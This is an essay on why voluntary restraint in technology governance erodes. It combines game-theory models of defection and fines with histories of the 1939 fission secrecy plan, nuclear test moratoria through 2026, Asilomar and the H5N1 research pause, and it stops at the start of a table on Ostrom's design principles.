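# Norms and laws as safeguards in technology governance: why voluntary restraint erodes and what durable rules require

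## What norms and laws are, and why people keep to them

Technology governance is the body of rules and practices through which societies steer the development and use of technologies. Some of these rules are laws, but many are not. Scientists agree to withhold a dangerous result, companies publish promises about products they will not build, and governments sign declarations that no court can enforce. Examples of such restraint range from physicists' attempts in 1939 to keep research on nuclear fission out of print to the safety promises that artificial intelligence (AI) companies have published in the 2020s. Some of it has lasted for decades, and some has failed within a few years. Explaining the difference requires a few definitions and an account of why anyone keeps to a rule that puts them at a disadvantage.

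### Kinds of rule

A norm is a shared rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. It carries no legal penalty. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a named organisation publishes and that no statute requires it to make or keep. Soft law consists of written guidelines, codes or accords that state expectations but carry no direct legal sanction. A statute is a rule that a legislature passes, with legal consequences for breach. The same rule can take more than one of these forms, as when a guideline and a statute forbid the same act, or a company publicly promises what its industry already expected of it.

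Codification turns a norm or voluntary commitment into a statute or binding regulation. Erosion is the weakening of a rule through breach, reinterpretation, rewriting or lack of enforcement, and it happens to statutes as well as to norms. Defection is the narrower case in which one party breaks a shared restraint for private gain while the others keep to it. Pre-emption occurs when a national law overrides a state or regional law on the same matter.

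Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that make them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards it will apply. The framework may include a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are not adequate. It may also include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. A third-party audit is a check of a developer's conduct or claims by an organisation the developer does not control.

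### How hard a law is

The border between law and other rules is less sharp than these definitions suggest. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) place rules on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it covers. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much power third parties, such as courts, have been given to interpret and apply it. The scales come from the study of international relations, but the paper's model of hard law is the national statute. When the US Congress caps emissions of a pollutant, the cap binds residents, its terms are unambiguous, and courts and agencies interpret and enforce it.

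Rules differ in how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they give third parties, and a rule can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and expressly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is binding but vague. It works because courts and agencies have built up precedents on what counts as a conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

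Vagueness does more damage where no such court exists. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern are usually the ones who interpret it there. A company likewise decides what its own voluntary commitment means, unless it has handed that decision to somebody else. Escape clauses have a similar effect. Most arms control agreements repeat a term of the 1963 treaty that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A competitor clause in a safety framework can similarly let the developer decide when it is released from its commitments.

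The scales measure the form of a rule, not its strictness or its effects. A more precise rule does not always constrain people more. Drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55. A softer instrument is also not always a failed attempt at a harder one. Parties who disagree, or who are unsure what rule they will want in a few years, can often agree on a soft text when they cannot agree on a binding one.

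### Why people follow a norm

People also follow rules that carry no legal obligation. To explain why, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people prefer to follow a norm on the condition that they believe certain things about other people.

The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, formally defines a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a given kind of situation, and prefer to follow it provided they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people expect them to follow it. Someone who loses either belief no longer prefers to comply. Some people also need to believe that those who expect compliance may reward it or punish a breach. Each person has their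 own idea of how many others are "enough".

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, contrasts social norms with moral norms. "I did not pay my dues because I know nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, but few people would accept the same kind of excuse for killing a prisoner.

On this account, a norm can exist while nobody follows it, because everyone in a group may be willing to comply but believe that the others will not. Restoring such a norm requires changing those beliefs. Compliance also depends, on this account, on what people think others are doing, and they may be wrong. Where conduct is private, breaches can spread while public support stays high. *The Rules We Live By* conjectures that norms of private conduct may outlive others for this reason, and may then decay very quickly once the scale of the breaches becomes public.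 This conjecture bears directly on research and engineering done in private.

### Two rivals and a shared restraint

Norms of this kind matter most where interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. For example, if two companies are developing the same risky technology, each one either holds back or goes ahead in each round, which might last a year.

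| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 each (R) | Company 0 (S), rival 5 (T) |
| **Company goes ahead** | Company 5 (T), rival 0 (S) | 1 each (P) |

The letters follow the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997): R is the reward for joint restraint, P the punishment when neither side holds back, T the temptation to defect alone, and S the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone. Going ahead gives a company 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival goes ahead too. Each company therefore does better by going ahead whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

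Repetition changes the calculation, because a company that commits a breach today may lose the other's restraint tomorrow. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one. It can also stand for the chance that the rivalry continues for another round, since the mathematics is nearly identical. Let q be the chance that the rival notices a breach. Suppose both companies follow what game theorists call the grim strategy, which Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out. Each company starts by holding back, continues as long as the other does, and goes ahead forever after any breach.

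The condition for restraint to survive then follows in four steps.

1. A company that breaches gains T − R in the current round. With the numbers above that is 2.
2. If the rival notices, both companies go ahead from the next round on, and the one that breached gets P instead of R every time. A loss of 1 in every future round is worth d + d² + d³ + … today, which adds up to d/(1 − d). The whole loss is therefore worth d·(R − P)/(1 − d).
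3. The rival notices only with chance q, so the expected loss is q·d·(R − P)/(1 − d).
4. Restraint survives if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives d·q·(R − P) ≥ (T − R)·(1 − d).

The same condition applies to a company that plans to breach in every round until its rival catches it, because each breach repeats the same gamble. The derivation assumes that a breach missed at the time is never discovered later, and that the rival cannot tell from its own poor results that something is wrong.

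| Temptation T | Chance q of notice | Lowest d at which restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

With the original payoffs and certain detection, a company will keep its promise only if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. That threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the payoff for going alone rises from 5 to 9, and to about 0.86 if the rival also misses half of all breaches. The same two companies, as patient as before, may therefore keep a promise while the technology is worth little and drop it once the market grows or the work becomes harder to observe.

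In the rows with T = 9, 0.75 is still the correct threshold for joint restraint, but joint restraint is no longer the best bargain open to the two companies. Game theorists usually require R to be at least the average of T and S, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns. Here the average is 4.5 and R is only 3, so two companies that could trust each other to alternate, one going ahead this year and the other next year, would earn more than by holding back together. The public, whose losses are not in the table, might well still prefer joint restraint.

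### Last rounds and new entrants

This argument fails if both companies know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to lose, so both go ahead. Both can foresee this in the round before, where holding back therefore gains them nothing, so they go ahead then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length act much as they do in games with no set end, except in the final few rounds. In theory, a small doubt about whether the other side reasons this strictly can be enough to sustain cooperation until the end is close.

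In a contest over technology, a company may believe it is in the last round even when it isn't. If it expects the winner of the current race to face no serious rival afterwards, its d is near zero. The left side of the condition is then also near zero, and even perfect detection cannot sustain restraint.

A third company that never joined the restraint and goes ahead regardless creates a different problem. Against that company, each of the original rivals gets 0 by holding back and 1 by going ahead, so both now have a reason to abandon a restraint that neither of them broke. The philosopher Philip Pettit has drawn attention to cases like this, with disarmament as the leading example, since a lone holdout can leave those who disarmed worse off than if nobody had. Not every outsider is so dangerous, because norms routinely survive some cheating and Bicchieri's account requires only that enough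 people conform. The danger depends on whether one outsider can take the prize, or do the harm, alone.

### What a law adds

Now suppose a statute forbids going ahead, and the authorities punish a breach with probability p by imposing a fine F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A breach still gains T − R in the current round, but it carries an expected fine of p·F. A breach brings no net gain when F ≥ (T − R)/p.

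With T = 5 and an even chance of punishment, the fine has to be at least 4. If the authorities punish only one breach in ten, it has to be at least 20. With T = 9, these minimums rise to 12 and 60. A fixed fine set by statute can therefore become too small to deter breaches as the technology becomes more valuable. The chance of punishment, p, depends largely on delegation, so a severe penalty achieves little if no agency has the staff or access to find breaches.

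The formula contains neither d nor the rival's behaviour, so an adequate fine deters an impatient company, works in the last round, and covers an entrant who promised nothing, provided the law can reach them. Bicchieri describes the same weighing of gain against expected punishment as a common economic account of norms, but criticises it for treating each person as deciding without regard to what others do. That is a serious objection to it as an account of norms, but a statute is largely meant to make compliance independent of what others do. Even so, p will probably soon fall if everyone else visibly ignores the law.

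Laws can also reinforce norms. A company with d = 0.4 will not keep the original restraint even if detection is certain, because it gains 2 from a breach and loses only about 1.33 from the end of cooperation. An expected fine of 0.4 a round is enough to close the gap, and is a fifth of what the law would need by itself. Such a small fine is enough because, after cooperation collapses, both companies would breach the restraint and pay the fine in every round.

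### When information is enough

Sometimes a company sincerely wants to avoid a dangerous product and would go ahead only for fear that its rival will. This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt after a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag together or either can desert to catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, each hunter gets 4 if both pursue the stag, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for pursuing the stag alone. For the companies, both holding back and both going ahead are stable outcomes, because in either case a company that switched alone would do worse.

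In such a game, a company will hold back without the threat of a fine if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice once the company thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same. That confidence is harder to reach with more players. If the restraint fails as soon as one party breaks it, and a company has five rivals who are each 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent.

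In an assurance game, a company that publicly holds back first gives its rival good reason to follow, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival defects and takes the payoff of 5. David Hume described a prisoner's dilemma in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps the other and both lose their harvest. A published promise or a third-party audit can therefore be enough in an assurance game but nearly useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders have trouble telling which game a company is in, because a company that intends to defect has good reason to claim it would hold back if its rivals did.

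A norm can turn the harder game into the easier one. In Bicchieri's account, once people accept a norm of cooperation, cheating a cooperator becomes less attractive than cooperating, and the dilemma becomes a game with two stable outcomes, in which either everyone follows the norm or nobody does. Repeating the game has a similar effect without changing anyone's values. Suppose each company chooses at the outset between the grim strategy and always going ahead, with d = 0.75, T = 5 and certain detection. Over the whole rivalry, two grim players earn 12 each, and two that always go ahead earn 4 each. In a mixed pair, the aggressive company earns 8 and the grim one 3. A company that expects restraint from its rival therefore does better by showing restraint too, since it earns 12 instead of 8.

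The further d exceeds its minimum, the less trust this takes. When d is 0.75, a company should choose the grim strategy if it sees at least a one-in-five chance that its rival will too. At 0.6 it needs even odds, and at 0.5 it has to be certain. If a restraint only just meets the condition, a rumour that the rival won't keep to it can therefore be enough to end it.

### What the model leaves out

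Some people hold back because they think going ahead is wrong, whatever others do. For them, T is much smaller than the market value of the technology, so the model exaggerates their temptation. Across people in general, the exaggeration may be small. Bicchieri reports that many psychological studies fail to find that people's own moral beliefs predict their conduct, and that their beliefs about what their group approves of predict it better.

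The model also omits reputation. In it, only the rival punishes a breach, but customers, employees and governments may notice a breach that the rival overlooks, and may react to it in dealings unrelated to the original restraint. Reputation then acts like an additional fine, whose size depends on whether those people care about the promise and can deal with someone else instead.

Disagreement about what counts as a breach is harder to add to the model, because the grim strategy assumes that both companies can always recognise a breach. If, in 5 per cent of rounds, one of them honestly mistakes the other's conduct for a breach, restraint will last twenty rounds on average and then end for good, even though neither company had defected. More forgiving strategies exist, such as tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move, but forgiveness makes testing the limits less risky.

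People can also avoid breaking a rule by staying out of situations in which it applies. Bicchieri takes an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who accepted that they had to share food and return favours. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid anyone they would have to share with, and they mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour.

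## 1939–2013: physicists and biologists restrain their own research

A restraint on research can end because somebody breaks it, or because the people who keep it relax it when new evidence suggests that the danger was smaller than they feared. Only the breach counts as erosion, but the two can look the same from outside because scientists go ahead with previously off-limits work in both cases. The restraints that physicists, biologists and nuclear-armed governments adopted from 1939 onwards include examples of both, and a few that are hard to classify.

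### Fission research, 1939–1946

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which is called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, fission might sustain itself in a chain reaction, which might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Europe as war approached, had been thinking about this possibility since 1933. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues correctly thought that the chain reaction he had in mind was unworkable, and they found secrecy alien to science.

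The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together what happened next from letters, cables and interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the rival group in Paris, that some physicists in New York might propose a halt to publication and that he would cable if they agreed on one. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The French concluded that the idea had been dropped, and in March they reported in print that fission releases neutrons.

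Fermi's first response to Szilard had been "Nuts!", but in March, days after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, he agreed to go along with the majority. The Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a full scheme to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would prove who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark.

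Two prominent British physicists quickly backed the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, but he drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen. A group in Washington promised to hold back future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States, joined too.

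Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years away and industrial power much closer. They needed to publish first to get money for that work. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. In Bicchieri's terms, they lacked the expectation that others would comply. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. An American news service made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, which made the Americans seem to be publishing what they wanted the French to keep secret.

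Szilard wanted the Americans to keep withholding their papers. He argued that they would know Joliot's results while Joliot did not know theirs, and Joliot would have to start withholding his too. The group had referred the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who judged the attempt hopeless. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted a warning to the British government and letters from German physicists to their education ministry and War Office.

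Any breach of the 1939 plan would have been easy to detect because it would have appeared in a journal, but detection would have helped little, since a single publication could destroy the value of everyone else's silence. Joliot had never promised to stay silent, and the plan failed before it became a norm, so its failure is not an example of erosion.

War soon stopped physicists in Britain, France and Germany from publishing, but American journals continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and at its April 1940 meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard was already withholding his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Pegram now asked a furious Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity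 later that year, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A correct figure would have removed one obstacle to a German reactor, though nobody can show that Germany would then have built one.

In June two physicists at Berkeley published a finding that was a step toward plutonium, not realizing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was using his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him every paper related to fission before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by mail. It cleared harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers, promising to publish them later under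 the original date. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, without any government official having taken part.

Szilard's 1939 plan had also included delayed credit and an editor's help, so the war better explains why Breit succeeded. France was collapsing, and the French group, which had refused to wait in 1939, was no longer competing to publish. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

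The bargain with authors held reasonably well. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted a paper on the element later named plutonium. According to APS News (2024), the editor of the *Physical Review* later sent the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 nuclear physics papers, including this one, with an opportunity to stop their publication. The papers were eventually published. Withholding research did not fully protect the secret, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British work on fission had vanished from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

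After the war, many of the scientists wanted to return to openness. Former members of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania worked out how the weapon functioned so that they could publish it. Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a legal category called restricted data. It covered information about making atomic weapons and the materials for them, unless the government released it. The maximum penalty for disclosure was death if the offender meant to injure the United States.

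Breit's committee had withheld selected papers from an otherwise open literature, whereas the Act made secrecy the default. The Act also applied to people who had not agreed to any restrictions, but it could not stop them from deducing secrets on their own. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, describes the case of Howard Morland, who worked out the secret of the hydrogen bomb without a security clearance. The government tried to suppress his drawings but eventually dropped the case.

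### Nuclear testing, 1958–2026

In the 1950s, nuclear testing began to raise the same problem between governments. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Public alarm about fallout was growing. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put pressure on the United States to follow.

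The main technical question was whether anyone could detect cheating. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too.

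All three countries rushed to carry out extra tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union was still testing a week later, which Eisenhower (1958) complained about in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. After that the moratorium held for almost three years, but it was never a single agreement, and its terms became looser. In 1959 the United States extended its pledge to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not resume testing until another country did, as Time reported. The American pledge then lapsed, and Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the country was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first.

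Officials in Washington had mixed feelings about this. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959, the vice president worries that a week-by-week suspension could become indefinite. Another official, Mr Gates, points out that there had always been some reason to postpone even safety experiments, such as a visit by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He also asks whether any release of nuclear energy counts as a weapons test, a question that still comes up.

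France, which was not part of the moratorium, carried out its first test in February 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of an early agreement. Military leaders in both countries pressed for new tests.

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

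The Soviet Union eroded the restraint when it resumed testing, going back on its public position for military advantage. Its negotiator defended the decision by saying that the United States was ahead in weapons development. Neither the United States nor Britain had tested, and nothing suggested that tests had become less dangerous. Still, it is too simple to call this the breach of an agreement, because the American pledge had expired 20 months earlier and Moscow could say that France had tested first. The restraint had no agreed text and no inspectors, and each government interpreted its own promise.

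The talks on a permanent ban had stalled over inspection. Washington wanted inspectors to visit sites where instruments had recorded a suspicious tremor, because an underground explosion can resemble an earthquake. The Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year, while the Americans asked for eight to ten and were privately willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country's position was.

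In July 1963 the negotiators stopped trying to ban underground nuclear tests and instead banned tests everywhere else, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside its borders. They agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty within two weeks. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect in October.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it first. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years. The treaty also made underground testing routine, and American agencies had begun preparing a series of larger underground tests in the month it was signed. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have breached the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the superpowers had an understanding that spared both of them public criticism over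 these leaks. Even a binding treaty can therefore weaken if its parties agree not to complain about possible breaches.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a full ban, followed in 1996 but is not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight have never ratified it (the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt), and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The restraint on testing is therefore largely a norm, supported by national moratoria and an international network of monitoring stations.

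Even so, its record is strong. The world has seen more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). North Korea carried out the last known test in September 2017. In January 2026, the gap since that test became the longest of the nuclear age, according to Lendon's *Good news* (2026).

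The norm is nevertheless under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would begin testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and a week later President Putin told his military to prepare. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports a State Department official's claim that a magnitude 2.75 event near China's old test site in June 2020 was almost certainly an explosion, muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the allegation a lie. The head of the CTBT's monitoring organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but can only observe explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

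Other seismic data are inconclusive too, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once it is in force. Cooperation in a repeated game depends on the chance of detecting a breach, which may be close to zero for a small enough explosion. Even if the accusation is false, it can then do some of the damage of a breach, because it gives the accuser a reason to carry out its own nuclear test.

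Some governments are trying to narrow the gap. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). Diplomacy has produced less. In mid-November a Russian envoy urged nuclear-armed states to observe their voluntary moratoria strictly but called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026). Days later Trump, Putin and President Xi of China issued a declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

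### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1982

In 1974, without a war to unite them, biologists paused their own work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg shelved the experiment. By 1973 the technique was easy enough for many laboratories to use, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

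Berg and ten colleagues replied on the academy's behalf in a July 1974 letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess them. The first kind gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Several of the signatories were among the people best placed to do this work, so the pause would also delay their own research.

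Berg later wrote that the pause was universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories, so his claim rests on the absence of known breaches. The claim is still plausible, because scientists gain little from experiments they cannot publish, and publishing would have exposed a breach. The pause was also short, since the promised meeting took place seven months later.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. Many participants disliked the idea of restrictions, but lawyers explained in one session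 that laboratories could be liable for accidents, which seems to have helped change their minds.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH is not a regulator and could not fine or prosecute anyone, but it could make compliance a condition of its grants. A university that lost NIH money would have lost much of its biology research, so the guidelines were nearly as binding as law for universities. They did not bind companies that took no federal money, and the first biotechnology firms were being founded that year. The NIH later invited companies to register their work voluntarily.

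Some researchers broke the guidelines. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of it months later from a report in *Science*. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without the approval he needed at home, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. In both cases the stakes for the researchers were high and outsiders could not observe the work directly.

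Local politicians were the first to extend the rules to everyone. When Harvard University planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of mainly lay residents to study the matter. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some added safeguards. The council wrote these terms into an ordinance in February 1977. The ordinance applied to companies as well as universities. It does not seem to have driven companies away, as the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

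Congress came close to doing the same nationally. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, and most would have extended the guidelines to private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the field. Scientists who had called for caution three years earlier now lobbied against the bills, which they considered rigid and out of date. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in late 1977, and none of the others passed.

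Some evidence supported their opponents. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. Government scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria infected the mice far less readily than the virus itself did, or not at all. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again several times by 1982, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

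The rules were relaxed in response to evidence, and most researchers changed what they did only after the rules changed. The San Francisco researchers, however, went ahead while the rule still applied. Their use of the carrier DNA was a breach, even though the DNA was later certified.

Many of the people who judged the risks had an interest in the outcome because they wanted to do the experiments. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists publicised the reassuring conclusion about epidemics while saying less about the doubts that remained. Her criticism weakens the case for relaxing the rules as far and as fast as the NIH did, but the relaxation was not a breach, because the agency proposed its revisions in public and could cite experimental results.

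Asilomar supports the claim that a small field can keep a short pause if its leaders join it and there is a date for reviewing it. It is weaker evidence that scientists can regulate themselves in general, though people often cite it as proof. The pause held, and nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to these experiments. But if the risks were overestimated, the lack of accidents is little evidence that the precautions worked. Researchers also had only a modest incentive to break the pause in 1974, when hardly any companies were involved and waiting delayed their work by months. The later rules relied on federal money and the threat of legislation.

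The organisers also reached agreement partly by setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. They concentrated on laboratory safety, which they felt able to settle in a few days. Journalists attended, but members of the public had no part in the decisions. Critics such as the historian Sheldon Krimsky thought the scientists had defined the problem so that only scientists could answer it. The argument over Harvard's laboratory a year later suggests that the public did want a say. The omission of weapons was more serious, because Soviet scientists took part at Asilomar while their government was building a secret programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons.

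### The influenza pause, 2012–2013, and its successors

The next well-known pause in biology concerned research on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Late in 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to withhold parts of papers by two NIH-funded teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. As in 1974, the scientists who promised to stop were the ones who would otherwise have done the research. The field was small enough for them to know most of their competitors, although an outsider would have had trouble detecting secret work.

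Agreement took longer than 60 days. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication and a longer pause. The advisory board reversed its position in March after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and both were published that year. The pause lasted until January 2013, when 40 researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their rules. They said that scientists in the United States or with American funding should wait until the US government had done the same.

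The signatories argued that the pause had served its purpose, because there had been time for discussion and several governments had decided on what terms the research could proceed. Critics objected that the researchers themselves had decided when the discussion was over. Nobody had broken the pause, so it did not end through erosion. Unlike in the recombinant DNA case, no new experiment had shown that the work was safer than people feared.

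In February 2013, the US Department of Health and Human Services published rules requiring an extra review before it funded certain H5N1 studies. Reviewers had to judge, among other things, whether the possible benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for a wider group of studies on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted that pause in December 2017, when the department adopted a new review process for research on potential pandemic pathogens.

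A broader federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind and to replace the policy within 120 days. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Under the order, an institution that commits a breach can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years, but this penalty has little effect on a company with no federal grants. The order therefore also asked officials to plan how to govern research done without federal money, and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to do so.

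## 1979–2013: what studies found about when norms hold

The fission plan, the nuclear test moratorium and the Asilomar pause differed in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest why some restraints last. Researchers have also studied groups that are easier to count and compare, including fishing villages, cattle ranchers, nuclear plant operators and chemical companies. Few of these groups were deciding whether to develop a new technology, but their members were also tempted to benefit from other people's restraint while exercising none.

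### Forests, fisheries and irrigation

Households that share a forest or a fishing ground face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which defection means taking too much. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users could not solve this problem themselves, and recommended government control or private ownership. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, worked with colleagues on a database of communities that had tried. The long-lasting ones had no particular rule in common, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom proposed eight "design principles" that describe how successful communities made and enforced their rules.

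Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 later studies and coded 77 cases. They split three principles in two, which gave eleven conditions. For each case they recorded which conditions were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully in the long term. Many studies did not mention every condition, so the totals differ from row to row.

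| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
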